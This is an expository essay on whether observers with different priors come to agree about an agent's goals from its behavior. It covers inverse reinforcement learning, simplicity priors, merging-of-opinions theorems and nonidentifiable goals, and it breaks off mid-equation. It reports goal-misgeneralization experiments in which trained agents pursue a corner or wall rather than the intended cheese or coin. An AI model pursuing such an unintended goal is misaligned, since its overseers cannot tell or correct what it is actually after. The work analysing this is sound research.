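# Whether observers with different priors come to agree on an agent's goals as they see more of its behavior

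## How an observer infers a goal from behavior

Goal inference is working out what an agent is trying to achieve by watching what it does. People constantly do this with one another, and psychologists have modeled how. Machine learning researchers have written programs that infer the goals of people, robots and, more recently, language models. An observer sees only the agent's acts and interprets them using her prior beliefs about its likely goals, so two observers with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same acts. Well-known theorems about learning from evidence suggest that these differences shrink to nothing as the observers see more of the same behavior. How far this holds for goals depends on how acts provide evidence about them.

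### From a goal to a predicted act

A goal, such as getting the cheese, predicts behavior only when combined with an assumption about how competently the agent pursues it. The observer therefore needs both a goal hypothesis and a planner. A goal hypothesis is a claim that the agent acts to bring about a stated outcome or to maximize a stated reward function (a rule that assigns a number to each state of the world). A planner turns a reward function into a policy, the rule for what the agent does in every situation. Together they give each possible act a probability, which the observer can compare with what the agent actually does.

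Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, treated everyday goal attribution in this way. Their model predicts roughly rational actions from goals, and the observer inverts it to infer goals from actions. Their 2009 paper, *Action understanding as inverse planning*, gave the approach its current name. Machine learning has a closely related method for inferring a reward function from behavior, called inverse reinforcement learning. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that earns a lot of reward.

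Early methods for the inverse problem returned a single reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), Ramachandran and Amir objected that behavior rarely contains enough information to identify just one. They gave the example of a decision problem with four states, in which at least three reward functions, each with its high reward on a different state, reasonably explain the same policy. They proposed computing a probability for every candidate reward function instead. Their method assumes that the agent is trying to maximize its total reward (and is not, say, making random moves to explore) and that its policy stays the same over time. The second assumption lets the observer treat each act as a separate piece of evidence and multiply the probabilities together.

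For a single act $a$ in a state $s$, the usual form of the likelihood, which Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write out in full, is

$$P(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{\alpha Q^*(s,a,R)}}{\sum_b e^{\alpha Q^*(s,b,R)}}$$

Here $Q^*(s,a,R)$ is the total reward the agent can expect under reward function $R$ if it takes act $a$ now and acts optimally afterward, with later rewards counting for somewhat less. The sum in the denominator runs over all the acts available to the agent. $\alpha$ represents the observer's confidence in the agent's competence. At $\alpha = 0$ every act is equally probable, so behavior carries no information about the goal. As $\alpha$ grows, the probability concentrates on the best act. This formula is the softmax. An agent that fits it makes mistakes, but it makes those that lose a lot of reward less often than those that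 lose little.

The softmax is a convention with some evidence behind it. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies in which it predicted human actions well. It accounts for random mistakes but not systematic ones, a limit that *The Neuro-Symbolic Inverse Planning Engine (NIPE)* (2023) acknowledges while still using the formula. Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) used a different planner in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, modeling an agent that plans a little way ahead, acts, and plans again. Their program could infer a goal from a failed attempt or a retraced path, and it did better than Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning on the same problems. Each choice of planner produces its own likelihood function, as *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024)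 notes, so the planner is a substantive assumption about the agent, and two observers may differ on it.

*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies the method to language models instead of mazes or robots. It infers a range of plausible reward functions from pairs of completions in which one is preferred to the other. Its likelihood, the Bradley–Terry model, is the softmax for a choice between two options.

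### Posterior odds in bits

Bayes' rule combines the likelihood with the prior, the probabilities an observer gives to the goal hypotheses before seeing any behavior. The full calculation requires a sum over every candidate reward function, which is usually out of reach. A comparison of two goals does not need it, because the sum is the same for both and cancels. What remains is the odds form of the rule. For goals $g_1$ and $g_2$ and a record $D$ of acts,

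$$\log_2 \frac{P(g_1 \mid D)}{P(g_2 \mid D)} = \log_2 \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)} + \sum_i \log_2 \frac{P(a_i \mid s_i, g_1)}{P(a_i \mid s_i, g_2)}$$

The left side of the equation is the posterior odds, and the right side is the prior odds multiplied by one likelihood ratio for each act. Taking base-2 logarithms turns this product into a sum measured in bits, where adding one bit doubles the odds. The prior contributes a fixed number of bits once. Each act then adds bits, subtracts bits, or leaves the total unchanged if both goals made the act equally probable.

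Ramachandran and Amir proposed several priors: a uniform prior for an observer with no information, priors that favor rewards near zero for problems where most states hardly matter, and a prior with peaks at high and low reward for problems with a few clear targets. Methods that don't specify a prior tend to have an implicit one. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, report a result that most of the non-Bayesian algorithms amount to searching for the single most probable reward function under some prior.

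### The simplicity prior and its language

One family of priors claims to be more than a matter of taste. It rests on Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simple explanations, and it measures simplicity by length of description. A simplicity prior gives a hypothesis $h$ the weight

$$w(h) = 2^{-\ell(h)}$$

where $\ell(h)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of $h$ in some chosen language. Each extra bit halves the weight. If one goal takes 10 bits more to describe than another, the prior odds against it are $2^{10}$, or 1,024 to 1.

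The idea comes from Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, and Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, give its standard modern defense. In their version, the description is a program written for a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program. A string of a thousand 9s is simpler than a string of a thousand random digits because a very short program can print the 9s, while a program that prints the random digits has to contain them. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, applied the idea to goals. They asked whether a system's behavior looks more like the pursuit of a goal or like a fixed table of responses, weighted the response rules by program length, and proposed the same kind of prior for reward functions.

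Goals written as programs are now used in practice as well as in theory. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, used a language model to recover reward functions from expert behavior as executable code. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers a demonstrator's intent as an open-ended Python program that takes a list of objects and their relations. An observer could count the characters in such programs, but the count would depend on Python and on the vocabulary the programmer had supplied. If the basic terms are objects, "reach the cheese" is shorter than "reach the place where the top and right walls meet", but the order may reverse if the basic terms are coordinates.

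Rathmanner and Hutter acknowledge that for any string, however complex, someone can design a universal machine on which its shortest program is one bit long. They regard such machines as pathological and exclude them by assuming that between any two natural programming languages there is a short interpreter, a program in one that runs everything written in the other. The description length of anything then differs between the two languages by at most the length of the interpreter. They concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural", and that the obvious approach of defining it by reference to an agreed standard machine is circular.

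The bound is also weaker for comparing two goals, because a change of language can lengthen one description and shorten the other. The prior odds can therefore shift by up to twice the interpreter's length, and practical interpreters are long. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) used the same rule to write a posterior over an agent's possible objectives, but they acknowledge that a useful prior over objectives is generally hard to define.

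### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

Langosco and colleagues also supplied a good test case. They trained a neural network to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes to a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When they later put the cheese in random places, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. But *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) studied the network more closely and found that the mouse went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a variant in which the cheese is usually but not always in the corner, so the goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the corner only occasionally lead to different behavior.

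Consider a simplified mouse of this last kind. It has one of two goals, the cheese or the corner, and in fact its goal is the corner. In most mazes the cheese lies in the corner, both goals predict the same moves with the same probabilities, and watching the mouse yields zero bits. Occasionally the cheese lies elsewhere and the mouse comes to a fork with the cheese down one branch and the corner down the other. This is a distinguishing situation, one in which the two goal hypotheses recommend different acts. (Abdel Sadek and colleagues define the term one-sidedly, by whether pursuit of the wrong goal costs the agent reward under the right one. For an observer who is weighing two hypotheses, the symmetrical version is enough.)

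At a fork, the mouse takes the branch toward its own goal with probability 0.9. Orseau and colleagues use a planner like this, which chooses a best act with a fixed probability and some other act otherwise. The softmax gives the same probability when $\alpha$ times the difference in value between the branches is about 2.2. A turn toward the corner is therefore nine times as probable if the mouse wants the corner as if it wants the cheese, so it provides $\log_2 9$, or about 3.17 bits, of evidence for the corner. A turn toward the cheese provides the same amount of evidence for the cheese.

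Two observers, Ann and Bob, watch this mouse. They see the same moves, agree about the planner, and both use a simplicity prior. They differ only in the reference language they use to measure the length of descriptions. The description of "cheese" is 10 bits shorter than that of "corner" in Ann's language and 10 bits longer in Bob's. Before the mouse moves, Ann's odds are 1,024 to 1 for the cheese and Bob's are 1,024 to 1 for the corner.

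Suppose the mouse turns toward the corner at its first fork. Ann's odds for the cheese fall to about 114 to 1, and Bob's for the corner rise to 9,216 to 1. After four such turns, Ann favors the corner by about 6 to 1, and Bob favors it by nearly 7 million to 1. The gap between their log odds was 20 bits at the start and never changes, because every act moves both of them by the same amount in the same direction. Their probabilities still draw together. Ann's probability for the corner has risen from 0.001 to about 0.87, while Bob's has moved from 0.999 closer to 1. Near certainty, even a huge difference in odds makes little difference in probability.

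### Three meanings of "washing out"

Orseau and colleagues write that the bias in a simplicity prior "quickly vanishes with evidence", and statisticians often say that the prior "washes out". "Washes out" can mean three things, and disputes over whether priors matter for inferring goals depend largely on which one a writer means.

Agreement can mean that forecasts of behavior merge, so that the largest difference between Ann's and Bob's probabilities for anything they may yet observe shrinks to zero. At the first fork, Ann gives the corner branch a probability of 0.10 and Bob gives it 0.90. After four turns toward the corner, their probabilities for the next fork are 0.79 and 0.90. The classical merging theorem, which covers observers who rule out the same things in advance, is about forecasts. The inequality behind the remark by Orseau and colleagues is too. It limits how much worse a weighted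 mixture of programs can predict than the best program in it. Rathmanner and Hutter likewise maintain that predictions become independent of the reference machine as the record grows. They consider this sufficient because decisions depend on predictions and, in their view, a model has no other use.

In a stronger sense, observers agree when their probabilities for the goals themselves converge. They can make identical forecasts without agreeing in this sense. Suppose the cheese never leaves the corner. Ann and Bob then give the same probability to every move they see, but Ann still gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that the mouse is after the cheese, and Bob is equally sure of the other goal. The two goals form an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that no available observation can distinguish. The disagreement doesn't affect their predictions until somebody moves the cheese, when Ann expects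 the mouse to follow it and Bob does not.

In the strongest sense, agreement means that both observers arrive at the true goal. If they do, and they share a planner, their goal probabilities and forecasts also converge. But two observers can also converge on the same wrong goal if the true one is missing from the list they both started with. Another experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows how easily this could happen. They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, beside a wall. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Observers who had considered only the coin and the wall as possible goals would have settled on the wall, whatever their priors. The researchers then made the wall passable, and in all 114 trials in which the agent reached it, the agent went straight through and kept moving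 right.

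## The view that shared evidence removes the influence of the prior

Critics of Bayesian methods have long objected that the conclusions depend on a prior that each observer is free to choose. The usual answer is that enough shared evidence makes the choice unimportant. Zaffora Blando's *Bayesian Merging of Opinions and Algorithmic Randomness* quotes the philosopher Patrick Suppes, who wrote in 1966 that a well-designed experiment "will swamp divergent prior distributions with the clarity and sharpness of its results". In 1963, Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage suggested that this merging of opinions is one reason people call empirical research objective. The view implies that Ann's and Bob's choice of reference language affects their conclusions about an agent's goals only until they have seen enough of its behavior. The mathematical results behind this view are strong, and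 they require surprisingly weak assumptions about the two observers.

### The Blackwell–Dubins theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the central result in 1962, and QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* gives a modern statement with a full proof. Let $P$ be Ann's probabilities for the mouse's whole infinite record of behavior and $Q$ be Bob's. Each observer gets these by averaging the predictions of the goal hypotheses, weighted by the prior. $Q$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $P$, written $Q \ll P$, if every event that has probability zero for Ann also has probability zero for Bob. After $n$ observations, the distance between their forecasts is

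$$d_n = \sup_A \left| P(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) - Q(A \mid x_1,\dots,x_n) \right|$$

where $A$ ranges over every event the record could settle, including events about the entire future, such as the mouse taking the corner branch at more than 80% of all forks it ever meets. The distance is 0 if the observers agree about everything and 1 if Ann is certain of something that Bob rules out.

The theorem is that if $Q \ll P$, then $d_n \to 0$ with $Q$-probability 1. If $P \ll Q$ as well, the same holds with $P$-probability 1. In that case the observers' probabilities are mutually absolutely continuous, meaning they agree on which events have probability zero, however much they disagree about the probabilities of other events. Both observers are then certain in advance that their forecasts will merge.

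The proof follows a single number, the ratio of the probabilities that the two observers gave to the record so far:

$$Z_n = \frac{Q(x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(x_1,\dots,x_n)}$$

By Ann's lights this ratio is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its present value. A martingale that never falls below zero cannot swing back and forth forever (except on records of probability zero), so $Z_n$ converges to a limit $Z_\infty$. Absolute continuity ensures that $Z_\infty$ is the ratio of the two observers' probabilities for the record as a whole, and that Bob gives probability 1 to its being greater than zero. Bayes' rule then turns the distance between their forecasts into a statement about how far the ratio still has to move:

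$$d_n = \frac{E_P\big[\,|Z_\infty - Z_n| \;\big|\; x_1,\dots,x_n\big]}{2 Z_n}$$

The numerator is the change in the ratio that Ann still expects, and it shrinks to zero as the ratio settles. (Rare but enormous values of the ratio could keep the expectation large, so the proof caps the ratio at some level and then raises the cap.) The denominator approaches a positive number, so $d_n$ goes to zero.

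For the mouse, the ratio starts at 1. If the mouse wants the corner, the ratio climbs toward 1,024, which is Bob's prior probability for the corner divided by Ann's. Once the ratio is close to 1,024, Bob has gained nearly all the advantage over Ann that his better prior could give him, and from then on they make nearly the same predictions.

### Seven forks

If the mouse wants the corner, nine forks in ten add 3.17 bits to the log odds for the corner and one in ten subtracts 3.17 bits. The average gain per fork is therefore 0.8 × 3.17, or about 2.54 bits, and seven forks add about 17.75 bits on average.

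| | Ann, before | Ann, after seven forks | Bob, before | Bob, after seven forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log odds for the corner (bits) | −10 | 7.75 | 10 | 27.75 |
| Odds for the corner | 1 to 1,024 | 215 to 1 | 1,024 to 1 | 226 million to 1 |
| Probability of the corner | 0.001 | 0.9954 | 0.999 | over 0.99999999 |

The log odds are still 20 bits apart, but the probabilities now differ by less than half a percentage point, down from more than 99 points at the start. The ratio $Z_n$ has reached about 1,019.

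These figures assume average evidence, but no single run of seven forks yields exactly 17.75 bits. In 48% of runs, the mouse turns toward the corner all seven times, and Ann's odds in favor of the corner rise to about 4,670 to 1. In 37% of runs, it turns that way six times, and her odds are about 58 to 1. In the remaining 15%, she still favors the cheese and needs to see more forks.

If the mouse keeps reaching forks forever, the distance $d_n$ in this example is exactly the difference between Ann's and Bob's probabilities for the corner. The infinite record reveals the goal, because in the long run a mouse that wants the corner takes that branch 90% of the time and a mouse that wants the cheese takes it 10% of the time. So if Ann and Bob disagree about the goal, they also disagree about the probability of an event in the record. QuantEcon derives the same equality for observers estimating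 the bias of a coin. Wherever this equality holds, observers whose forecasts merge also come to agree about goals.

### Why any two universal languages will do

So far Ann and Bob have considered only two goals. An observer with a full simplicity prior considers every goal that a program can describe, and one might expect that two observers with different reference languages would eventually rule out different things. They do not, because of the invariance theorem of algorithmic information theory. For any two universal languages $U$ and $V$ there is a constant $c$ such that, for every hypothesis $h$,

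$$\ell_U(h) \le \ell_V(h) + c$$

The constant $c$ is the length of an interpreter for $V$ written in $U$. Under a simplicity prior, Ann's weight for any goal is therefore at least $2^{-c}$ times Bob's, apart from a constant factor that makes each observer's weights add up to 1. Ann and Bob assume the same planner, so they agree on an event's probability under each goal, and each observer's overall probability for the event is a weighted sum of these. Ann's probability for any event is therefore also at least a fixed positive fraction of Bob's, and if hers is zero, his must be too. An interpreter for $U$ written in $V$ gives the converse, so the two observers' probabilities are mutually absolutely continuous.

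Merging requires only that the interpreter be finite, not that it be short, as Rathmanner and Hutter assume. It therefore occurs even for the machines they call pathological, but a longer interpreter allows a larger gap in log odds, so merging can take longer.

The same reasoning also applies to agreement between an observer and the truth. Zaffora Blando points out that a weighted mixture of probability measures assigns positive probability to any event that one of its components assigns positive probability, and that one of the two measures in a merging theorem can represent the true chances instead of someone's opinion. If Ann's list includes the mouse's actual goal with positive weight, then the true probabilities governing the mouse are absolutely continuous with respect to Ann's. Her forecasts therefore merge with the true probabilities, and so do Bob's.

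Both results require the observers to share a list of possibilities and a planner, and merging can fail completely if they do not. The invariance theorem also depends on measuring simplicity by program length alone. Orseau and colleagues note that it becomes much weaker under the speed prior, which also considers running time.

### "Almost surely"

Merging happens with probability 1, or "almost surely", so it can still fail on exceptional records. A mouse that turned toward the corner, then the cheese, and kept alternating forever would produce one. Each pair of turns cancels out, so Ann's log odds for the corner move between −10 and −6.83 bits, Bob's move between 10 and 13.17, and the two never agree. Both observers give this infinite record probability zero, because each of their hypotheses implies a 90–10 split in the long run and the alternating mouse splits its turns evenly. They can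 ignore the exception if they are right that the mouse wants one of the two things and errs at random a tenth of the time, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will come to agree if they are wrong.

The Blackwell–Dubins theorem may not apply when goals vary continuously, as rewards with real-valued weights do. QuantEcon gives the example of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. A skeptic initially expects heads about 11% of the time and an optimist about 89%. Both spread their probability smoothly over every possible bias, so neither gives positive probability to a bias of exactly 0.65, and the theorem does not cover this coin. Their opinions still merge, but proving this requires the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, which shows that both posteriors approach the same bell curve. In the simulation, the distance $d_n$ fell from 0.99 to 0.23 over 600 flips. By then the observers' forecasts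 for the next flip differed by about one percentage point, so most of the remaining disagreement was about flips far in the future.

### From forecasts to goals

Joseph Doob's consistency theorem of 1949 gives a condition under which an observer's beliefs converge on the true hypothesis, here the agent's goal. Suppose the goal is drawn at random from the observer's prior and the agent then acts on it forever. If some rule would recover the goal from the complete infinite record with probability 1, then the observer's posterior concentrates on the true goal with probability 1, for every goal except, at most, a set to which her prior gives probability zero. When the observations are independent repetitions of one experiment, the condition reduces to identifiability, meaning that different hypotheses imply different probabilities for the data.

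The proof again uses a martingale, this time the observer's probability for a particular goal. This probability converges to the one she would assign if she had seen the whole record. If the whole record determines the goal, that limit is 0 or 1.

A simplicity prior has no such exceptions, because it gives every goal that a program can describe some positive weight, so none of them can belong to a set of probability zero. Ann and Bob both converge on the true goal, whichever goal on the list it is, as long as the record keeps separating it from its rivals. A mouse that meets only finitely many forks in its life doesn't satisfy this condition, because no finite number of noisy turns can exclude either goal.

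The exceptions are more troublesome when the observer spreads her prior over a continuum. *Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) reviews David Freedman's 1963 results on repeated trials with fixed but unknown chances. If each trial has finitely many possible outcomes, an observer converges on the true chances as long as her prior gives positive probability to every neighborhood of them. With infinitely many possible outcomes, a prior can meet this condition and still lead the observer to grow ever more confident in the wrong hypothesis, even on ordinary data.

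Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *KD-BIRL*, proved what they describe as the first such guarantee for a Bayesian method of inferring rewards. Their method estimates the likelihood from examples, without assuming a softmax. The observer starts with demonstrations by experts whose reward functions she already knows, such as clinicians who wrote down the aim of each treatment. She then judges how well a candidate reward function explains a new expert's act by checking whether experts with similar rewards did similar things in similar states. As both sets of demonstrations grow, for any $\epsilon > 0$,

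$$P\big(\{R : \lVert p(\cdot \mid R) - p(\cdot \mid R^*) \rVert_{1} < \epsilon\} \,\big|\, \text{data}\big) \to 1$$

Here $R^*$ is the true reward function and $p(\cdot \mid R)$ is the distribution of states and actions that a reward function $R$ predicts. The theorem assumes that the candidate reward functions form a closed and bounded set, that the known examples cover this set well, and that the prior gives positive probability to reward functions whose predictions are arbitrarily close to those of $R^*$. Two very different priors can both meet the last condition.

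The posterior therefore converges on the equivalence class of $R^*$ and not on $R^*$ itself. The proof treats each equivalence class as a single hypothesis, so different hypotheses make different predictions by definition. This makes the hypotheses identifiable, and the proof then applies Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 consistency theorem. The proof gives no rate of convergence.

In one experiment by Mandyam and colleagues, a five-by-five grid had a reward in the upper right square. The average of the posterior put the highest reward in the correct square but gave wrong values to some others. They still count this estimate as belonging to the equivalence class, because an agent following it would go to the same square. The theorem also allows Ann and Bob to keep disagreeing about a mouse whose cheese never leaves the corner.

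### What "quickly vanishes" refers to

The remark by Orseau and colleagues that prior bias "quickly vanishes" concerns forecasts of a device's outputs. Their framework starts from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and explaining it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. A falling stone is easier to predict from physics, a Go program is easier to predict by assuming it wants to win, and a thermostat is about equally simple either way. Orseau and colleagues assign probabilities to the two kinds of explanation by giving weight ½ to a mixture $M_d$ of "devices", which map the history of inputs and outputs directly to the next output, and weight ½ to a mixture $M_g$ of "agents", which choose outputs to serve a utility function.

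If each device $d$ has weight $w_d = 2^{-\ell_d}$, the mixture contains the true device $d^*$ as one of its terms and can never give the outputs $y$ less than $w_{d^*}$ times the probability that $d^*$ gives them. Taking logarithms,

$$\log_2 \frac{1}{M_d(y)} - \log_2 \frac{1}{d^*(y)} \le \log_2 \frac{1}{w_{d^*}} = \ell_{d^*}$$

The left side is the total extra surprise, in bits, that the observer accumulates over the whole record because she did not know the true device from the start. If the device has a 300-bit description, this total is at most 300 bits, however long she watches. Her forecasts must therefore become, on average, almost as good as the true device's. The same algebra applies to goals. Ann's extra surprise can't exceed $\log_2 1{,}025$, or about 10 bits, and she has accumulated nearly all of it after seven average forks.

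This limit on bad forecasts is not a limit on wrong beliefs about goals, and their own formula for agents provides an example. They suppose that the observer doesn't know how often the agent makes mistakes, and they average over all error rates from 0 to 1, giving each equal weight. At a fork with two branches, a goal then gives a record of $T$ turns, $k$ of them in its favor, the probability

$$\frac{1}{(T+1)\binom{T}{k}}$$

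The value is the same for $k$ and $T-k$, so the corner and the cheese always explain the record equally well. After seven straight turns toward the corner, Ann and Bob both expect another one with probability 8/9. Yet Ann is still 1,024 to 1 in favor of the cheese. She concludes that the mouse wants the cheese and is exceptionally bad at getting it. Evidence would start to count again if the observers assumed that the mouse is right more often than it is wrong. (In the paper's own grid world the system has four possible moves instead of two, which breaks the exact tie.)

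A similar limit applies to the question of whether the system has a goal at all. An agent that a computer can simulate is also a device, and Orseau and colleagues note that describing it as a device adds at most $c$ bits, the length of an interpreter for agents. The universal device mixture therefore assigns any behavior at least $2^{-c}$ times the probability that the agent mixture assigns it. An observer who starts at even odds can thus never reach odds above $2^c$ to 1 that she is watching an agent, and $c$ depends on the reference language.

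### Belot's charge of arrogance

Belot objects that, by the convergence theorems, a Bayesian observer gives probability 1 to her own eventual success before seeing any evidence, and he argues that for some problems this confidence is absurd. One such problem, restated for the mouse, is whether it will ever reach a point after which it always turns the same way. No finite record can answer this, because a mouse that has turned toward the corner a thousand times may still turn toward the cheese, and a mouse that has turned erratically may later keep to one direction.

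Belot calls an observer open-minded about such a question if, whatever she has seen, some further evidence would raise her probability for "yes" to at least one half and other evidence would bring it below one half. An adversary can then keep her changing her mind forever. He shows her corner turns until she thinks the mouse has probably settled, mixes in cheese turns until she thinks it probably has not, and repeats. She gave such records probability zero at the outset.

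These records are typical in a sense Belot takes from topology. Suppose two players alternately extend a record, each adding as many turns of the mouse as they like. A set of records is typical if the second player can always force the resulting record into it. The second player can always force a record on which the observer fails, by adding one run of turns that raises her probability and another that lowers it. Other methods of answering the question also fail on typical records, but the people who use them can admit it, whereas Bayesians are, in Belot's words, "forbidden to think that there is any chance that they will be fooled".

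Adam Elga's reply, *Bayesian Humility*, focuses on the theorems' assumption of countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of an infinite sequence of mutually exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Bayesians who don't regard this rule as a requirement of rationality can be as humble as they like. Elga also argues that giving it up makes Bayesianism no more vulnerable to the charge of excessive subjectivity. But this defense is of little use to Ann and Bob, because a simplicity prior distributes its weight over a countable list of programs and so has countable additivity built in. Without the rule, the convergence of martingales also no longer holds in general.

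Huttegger, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, keeps the rule but questions whether the failures matter. No observer can be open-minded about every question in Belot's sense, because she would have to give positive probability to each of uncountably many infinite records. Closing one's mind early can also be reasonable. An observer who believes she is watching a coin with a fixed bias may conclude, after one head and one tail, that the sequence will never become constant. Ann and Bob similarly rule out from the start that the mouse will ever settle completely, because they think it errs at a tenth of all forks.

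Huttegger's main argument is that real observers see only finite records. At least if an observer gives every finite record some probability, any such record could continue in a way that leads her to succeed or in a way that leads her to fail. He therefore recommends a version of probability theory, due to Andrey Kolmogorov, that treats two events as the same if they differ only by a set of probability zero. Because the failures have probability zero, convergence has no exceptions in this version. This result is limited because the observer's own prior determines which events have probability zero, and Huttegger acknowledges that different priors lead to different versions of the structure. In a later paper, *Rethinking Convergence to the Truth* (2022), he accepts that standard probability theory can't adequately express the possibility that some hypotheses are forever beyond the reach of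 finite evidence, and he proposes a nonstandard theory instead. Zaffora Blando's *Pride and Probability* found that success is typical in Belot's own topological sense for several natural classes of problems, but that sufficiently complex classes always include problems for which failure is typical.

Inferring a goal from a list of programs is one of the easier cases, because each goal on the list has positive prior weight. Any set of records with probability zero under the observer's prior therefore also has probability zero under each goal. If the record determines the goal, she will eventually converge on the true goal with probability one, whichever goal on the list it is. Belot's objection still applies to her confidence in the list itself, because her certainty of success follows from her prior and provides no independent support for it.

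The case that matters most for goals is one in which even an infinite record would leave a proposition unsettled. Huttegger and Belot agree that an observer's probability for the proposition still converges in this case, but that the limit need not be 0 or 1 and she has no reason to expect it to be.

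## The view that some goals can never be told apart by what is observed

If two goals recommend the same acts in every situation an agent ever meets, its behavior cannot reveal which one it has, and observers who start out disagreeing about the two will go on disagreeing however much they see. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, note that the paper that introduced inverse reinforcement learning in 2000 already acknowledged that several reward functions can fit the same behavior. Proponents of this view accept the merging theorems but deny that they settle questions about goals.

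### Frozen odds

Suppose that goals $g_1$ and $g_2$ give the same probability to every act in a record $D$. Every likelihood ratio is then 1, every act adds $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits, and the posterior odds equal the prior odds:

$$\frac{P(g_1 \mid D)}{P(g_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(g_1)}{P(g_2)}$$

The length of the record does not appear in this equation, so a million acts leave the odds where one act does.

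The same reasoning gives the limit of an observer's beliefs. Let $[g^*]$ be the equivalence class of the true goal. The probability of any goal $g$ in the class is the probability of the class times the probability of $g$ within it. Evidence can change the first factor, but it cannot change the second, because all members of the class have the same likelihood. If the record eventually separates the true goal from everything outside the class, the first factor goes to 1, and

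$$\lim_{n \to \infty} P(g \mid D_n) = \frac{P(g)}{\sum_{h \in [g^*]} P(h)} \quad \text{for } g \in [g^*]$$

Every other goal goes to zero. The observer ends up with her original prior over the class, rescaled to add up to 1.

Adding a third possible goal for the mouse illustrates both parts of this result. Suppose the mouse might also want water, and the cheese always stays in the corner. At each fork, one branch leads to the water and the other leads to the corner with the cheese. Ann gives water a probability of 0.9 and Bob gives it 0.1. They divide the rest between cheese and corner as before, Ann at 1,024 to 1 for the cheese and Bob at 1,024 to 1 for the corner. On average, seven forks together supply 17.75 bits of evidence against water.

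| | Ann, before | Ann, after seven forks | Bob, before | Bob, after seven forks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants water | 0.9 | 0.00004 | 0.1 | 0.0000005 |
| Wants the cheese | 0.0999 | 0.999 | 0.0009 | 0.001 |
| Wants the corner | 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.899 | 0.999 |
| Will take the corner branch next | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

Ann's and Bob's forecasts started 64 percentage points apart and are now practically identical. Their probabilities for the cheese, however, have gone from 10 points apart to almost 100. The evidence ruled out water, which moved Ann's probability to the goal she favored within the class and Bob's to the one he favored. Shared evidence can therefore widen a disagreement about goals while removing a disagreement about behavior.

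Economists have long known this problem as nonidentification. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, says that there is "no Bayesian free lunch". An observer with a proper prior can always carry out the calculation, but for some quantities her posterior will be identical to her prior. *Robust Bayesian Method for Refutable Models* (2024) makes the point by factoring the prior:

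$$\pi_s = \pi_{s \mid F} \times \pi_F$$

Here $\pi_F$ is the observer's belief about the distribution $F$ of the data, and $\pi_{s \mid F}$ is her belief about the underlying structure $s$ once $F$ is known. She can update only the first. Ann's opinion about water is part of $\pi_F$, and her opinion about cheese versus corner is part of $\pi_{s \mid F}$.

*Estimation Under Ambiguity* concludes that a badly chosen prior is more of a concern in such models because its effect persists as data accumulate. In *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics* (2026), the policy that a Bayesian would choose depends on the part of the prior that data cannot revise, even with unlimited data. The paper recommends judging each policy by its worst case over every possible version of that part. An observer of the mouse who followed this advice would be nearly certain that it did not want water, but would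 let the probability that it wanted the cheese range from 0 to 1.

### What merging leaves untouched

The odds between two goals can stay fixed without contradicting the Blackwell–Dubins theorem, because the distance $d_n$ covers only events that the record could settle. If the cheese never leaves the corner, the record cannot settle whether the mouse wants the cheese. Doob's theorem does not apply to this pair of goals, because even the complete record does not determine which one the mouse has.

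The theorem must also cover the possibility that somebody will move the cheese one day, because "the cheese moves and the mouse goes after it" is an observable event. Suppose Ann and Bob both give a 1% probability to the cheese ever leaving the corner. Ann then gives the event a probability of at most 1%, and Bob gives it nearly zero. This disagreement adds at most one percentage point to $d_n$, although they disagree almost completely about what the mouse would do if the cheese did move. As they see more mazes with the cheese in its usual place, both become surer that it will never move. Their forecasts merge for that reason, but their conditional forecasts about what would happen if it moved never converge.

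If somebody does move the cheese, the mouse faces a situation where goals in the class lead to different behavior, so the class splits in two and the odds begin to change. An equivalence class therefore depends on the situations in the record as well as on the goals. Some classes would split if the observer saw the agent somewhere new, while others would remain intact in any environment.

### Reward functions that fit the same behavior

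Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separated these two cases. They assume an agent that always acts optimally and a reward function $R$ that assigns a number to each state. A theorem from the founding paper of the field identifies every reward function that fits an observed policy $\pi$. $R$ fits if and only if, for every action $a$,

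$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0$$

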